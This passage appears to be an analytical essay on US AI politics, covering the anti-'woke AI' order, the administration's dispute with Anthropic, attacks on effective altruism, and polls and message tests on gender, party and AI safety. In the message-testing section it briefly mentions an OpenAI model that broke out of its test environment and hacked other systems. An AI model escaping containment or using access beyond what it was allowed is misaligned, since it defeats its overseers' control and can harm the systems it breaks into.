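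The broad definition of DEI covers changing how a model represents race or sex, building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and discriminating by race or sex. AI ethics researchers also oppose such discrimination, though they often disagree with the administration about what counts as discrimination. If an image generator draws every surgeon as a man, its developer might make it draw some as women and call this correcting a bias, while an official might call it manipulation.

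The order is narrower than its title suggests. It applies to what agencies buy, and says the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market. Companies can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing the standing instructions they give a model, and agencies can make exceptions for national security systems. The order doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, and it uses the phrase "existential threat" only for the danger it says DEI poses to reliable AI. It therefore gives companies that want federal contracts a reason to keep safety research well away from research on bias, as the cautious side recommends.

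### How Anthropic became "woke"

Anthropic's experience suggests that this separation offers only limited protection. In October 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win rules that would favour it. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was replying to an essay by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature".

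Anthropic tried to reassure the Trump administration. Clark said the two were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan's (2025) *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. 404 Media covered the company's assurance about its politics under the headline *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

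*Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* describes Anthropic's negotiations with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025, the month of the order against woke AI, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn it asked to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed, with two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that kill without human control.

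By then officials were using "woke" very loosely. *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the administration had repeatedly applied the word to AI safeguards in general. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that his department would build "war-ready weapons" and that its AI "will not be woke". When Anthropic kept its two exceptions, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. Neither man's post mentioned race, gender or diversity.

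A federal judge temporarily blocked these measures on 26 March, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, though this was a preliminary ruling on who was likely to win the case. Claude's terms for government users had prohibited both uses since March 2025, and the department had apparently not objected before seeking the new contract.

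### The campaign against effective altruism

The attacks widened in September 2026, after several AI executives called for slower development. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the danger a hoax and accused Democrats of stirring up panic. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, calling the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian".

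*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo by a Trump political adviser that circulated in the White House. In it, the adviser accuses effective altruism of putting foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families, future people before the living, and possible machine minds before Americans. The adviser also brings up abortion and veganism. These are mostly attacks on the causes effective altruists choose and on the impartiality behind those choices. Sending money to Malawi because it does more good there than in Michigan can offend nationalists even if effective altruists say nothing about racism.

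Critics have also used members' opinions on social issues. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, notes that some members favour open borders or think gender is a social construct, and that hostile social media posts have used both views. An organisation can control its press releases but not what thousands of members, most of whom lean left, have written online.

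### Other reasons for the attacks

The administration had many reasons to attack Anthropic that were unrelated to race or gender. It says that regulation would let China catch up. According to Forlini, it also worries that slower development would bring down a stock market that AI shares have lifted. Basu adds that Trump sees the boom in data centres and chip factories as his own achievement. The February dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI.

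Partisanship mattered as well. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had also called for slowing down, but Trump's allies chose Amodei as the face of "doomerism". Sources told Curi and Caputo that his politics made him an easy target, and that people around Trump thought Anthropic employed too many liberals and former Biden officials. Altman had also sided with Anthropic over the military contract and suggested that most of the field shared its limits, according to *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). If similar warnings brought Amodei more hostility than the others, their wording can't fully explain it.

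Distancing itself from EA didn't protect Anthropic either. Amodei has said he isn't a member, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, has said she doesn't identify with the term, but the memo still named both as part of the movement's network.

This shows that a company can be careful about social-justice language and still be called "woke" once it opposes the government on something important. The care may still have helped. Anthropic won a large military contract in the same month as the order against woke AI, and a company known for campaigning against racism might not have. A reputation for neutrality probably helps most when officials have no other quarrel with an organisation.

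### Men, women and the parties

Among voters, gender divides opinion on AI more than party does. George and Manalese (2025), in *The Gender Trust Gap in AI*, report a survey of Californians by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute:

| View | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make California's economy better | 36% | 18% |
| AI will help them as informed voters and citizens | 41% | 25% |
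| Support government use of AI in personal or community decisions | 16% | 8% |
| Support compulsory teaching about AI in schools | 53% | 38% |

The party gaps were much smaller. For example, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed the federal government using AI in decisions that affect them. George and Manalese also cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which American women were about twice as likely as men to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

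A newer and larger survey found a smaller gender gap. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 Americans whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future. Among women, 40% were optimistic and 43% pessimistic, compared with 48% and 39% among men. Among racial groups, Black respondents were the most optimistic, at 47% to 33%, and white respondents without degrees were the least, at 41% to 43%. People who are hopeful about AI can still want protection from a biased hiring program, but campaigners can't assume that Black voters already share the general alarm about AI.

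Women's greater concern about AI may have causes other than discrimination. George and Manalese suggest biased data, sexual deepfakes and job losses as possible causes, but say that the question needs more research. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), women made up 57% of the people concerned about AI's effect on mental health and 54% of those concerned about lost jobs, but only 46% of those concerned about bias. A campaign to attract more women might therefore do better to start with jobs or mental health.

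Conservative politicians do support action against some harms to women. Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. When Britain's institute stopped working on bias, it kept AI-generated child abuse images in its remit. Both governments could treat these harms as crimes without anyone having to agree on a theory of sexism.

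### Whether bias divides the parties more than safety does

American voters of both parties say they want AI companies under control. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an advocacy group's poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans). *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no effect of political ideology on support for regulating AI across seven countries.

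Voters also seem unconvinced by the argument about China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in February 2026 that they preferred rules even if America might lose its lead. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a Fox News poll from that May in which 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. All these surveys came before Trump's campaign in September, which may since have moved some Republicans towards his position. The overall figures show little sign of this so far. A later Politico poll, which Forlini cites, found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

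Politicians are more divided than voters, and the cautious side's argument is mainly about politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) used surveys from 2022 and 2023 to estimate how Republican officials' support for various policies differed from that of other officials. A negative number means less Republican support:

| Policy | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
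| Rules for AI in parole and sentencing | −0.397 |
| Checks for bias in hiring software | −0.386 |
| Government regulation of AI in general | −0.363 |
| Rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair | −0.307 |

The partisan gap on hiring checks is almost the same as the gap on regulation in general, which suggests that bias is not an unusually partisan subject. This counts against the idea that adding bias to a bill would make a neutral subject partisan, since Republican officials already supported regulation less overall. The evidence is old, though, and the argument over "woke AI" may have widened the gap on bias since 2023.

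### Which messages work

Researchers have also tested what moves people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that dangers to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction had the least potential in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a similar result from a British trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. The research group Social Change Lab had people read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100.

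A message can still include future catastrophes if it starts with present problems. In summer 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with all four groups. It began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then described an OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would react this way, but the result suggests that a message doesn't need a separate version for each party or sex.

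Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* drew on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults. Only one of the messages Diffusion tested appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. It presented regulation as a way to rein in billionaires who control technology. This is close to Winner's idea that technology distributes power, but in everyday language.

These tests compare different dangers and different ways of presenting regulation. Researchers could test what speaking about race and gender does by giving everyone the same message about AI safety, adding a passage about discrimination for a random half, and comparing the passage's effect on Democrats and Republicans. They could then repeat the test with a passage that describes the same harm in plain terms, such as a bank's software refusing a loan to a qualified Black couple. That would separate people's reactions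 to the subject from their reactions to the language of social justice.

AI safety groups have built at least one broad coalition without taking a position on race or gender. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. People who agree on almost nothing else could sign because the demand was so short. Such a coalition is harder to hold together when its members have to agree on the details of a law, or on what to give up to get it passed.

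### Distrust on the left

Avoiding social-justice language hasn't gained AI safety much support on the left either. A former Biden official told Politico that people in Silicon Valley see effective altruists as almost as left-wing as Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

Much of the left's criticism is about money. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that EA now mainly supports a small, privileged subculture around the technology industry. Coefficient Giving granted about $840 million in 2025, of which nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks and about $150 million (18%) to global health and development. Those proportions have probably changed since the funder raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026.

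Jacobin also argues that AI safety can't be a neglected cause when Anthropic has just offered shares to the public at a value of around $1.5 trillion. But that value reflects what investors expect the company to earn, and is weak evidence of how much anyone spends on safety. The article's better argument is that money for safety can speed up the technology its donors fear, because training models on human feedback, which was meant to make them safer, also made them much more capable.

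Critics outside the left make this complaint too. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that EA has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants "humanists" to take the lead. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, defends the movement by pointing to bed nets, cheaper housing and the removal of lead from paint, and adds that AI safety is becoming a separate movement.

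Speaking more about racism wouldn't answer these objections. A union or civil rights group considering a joint campaign will probably want to know who funds its partners and how independent those partners are of the companies they hope to regulate. Many AI safety organisations would have to say that their money comes from fortunes made in technology.
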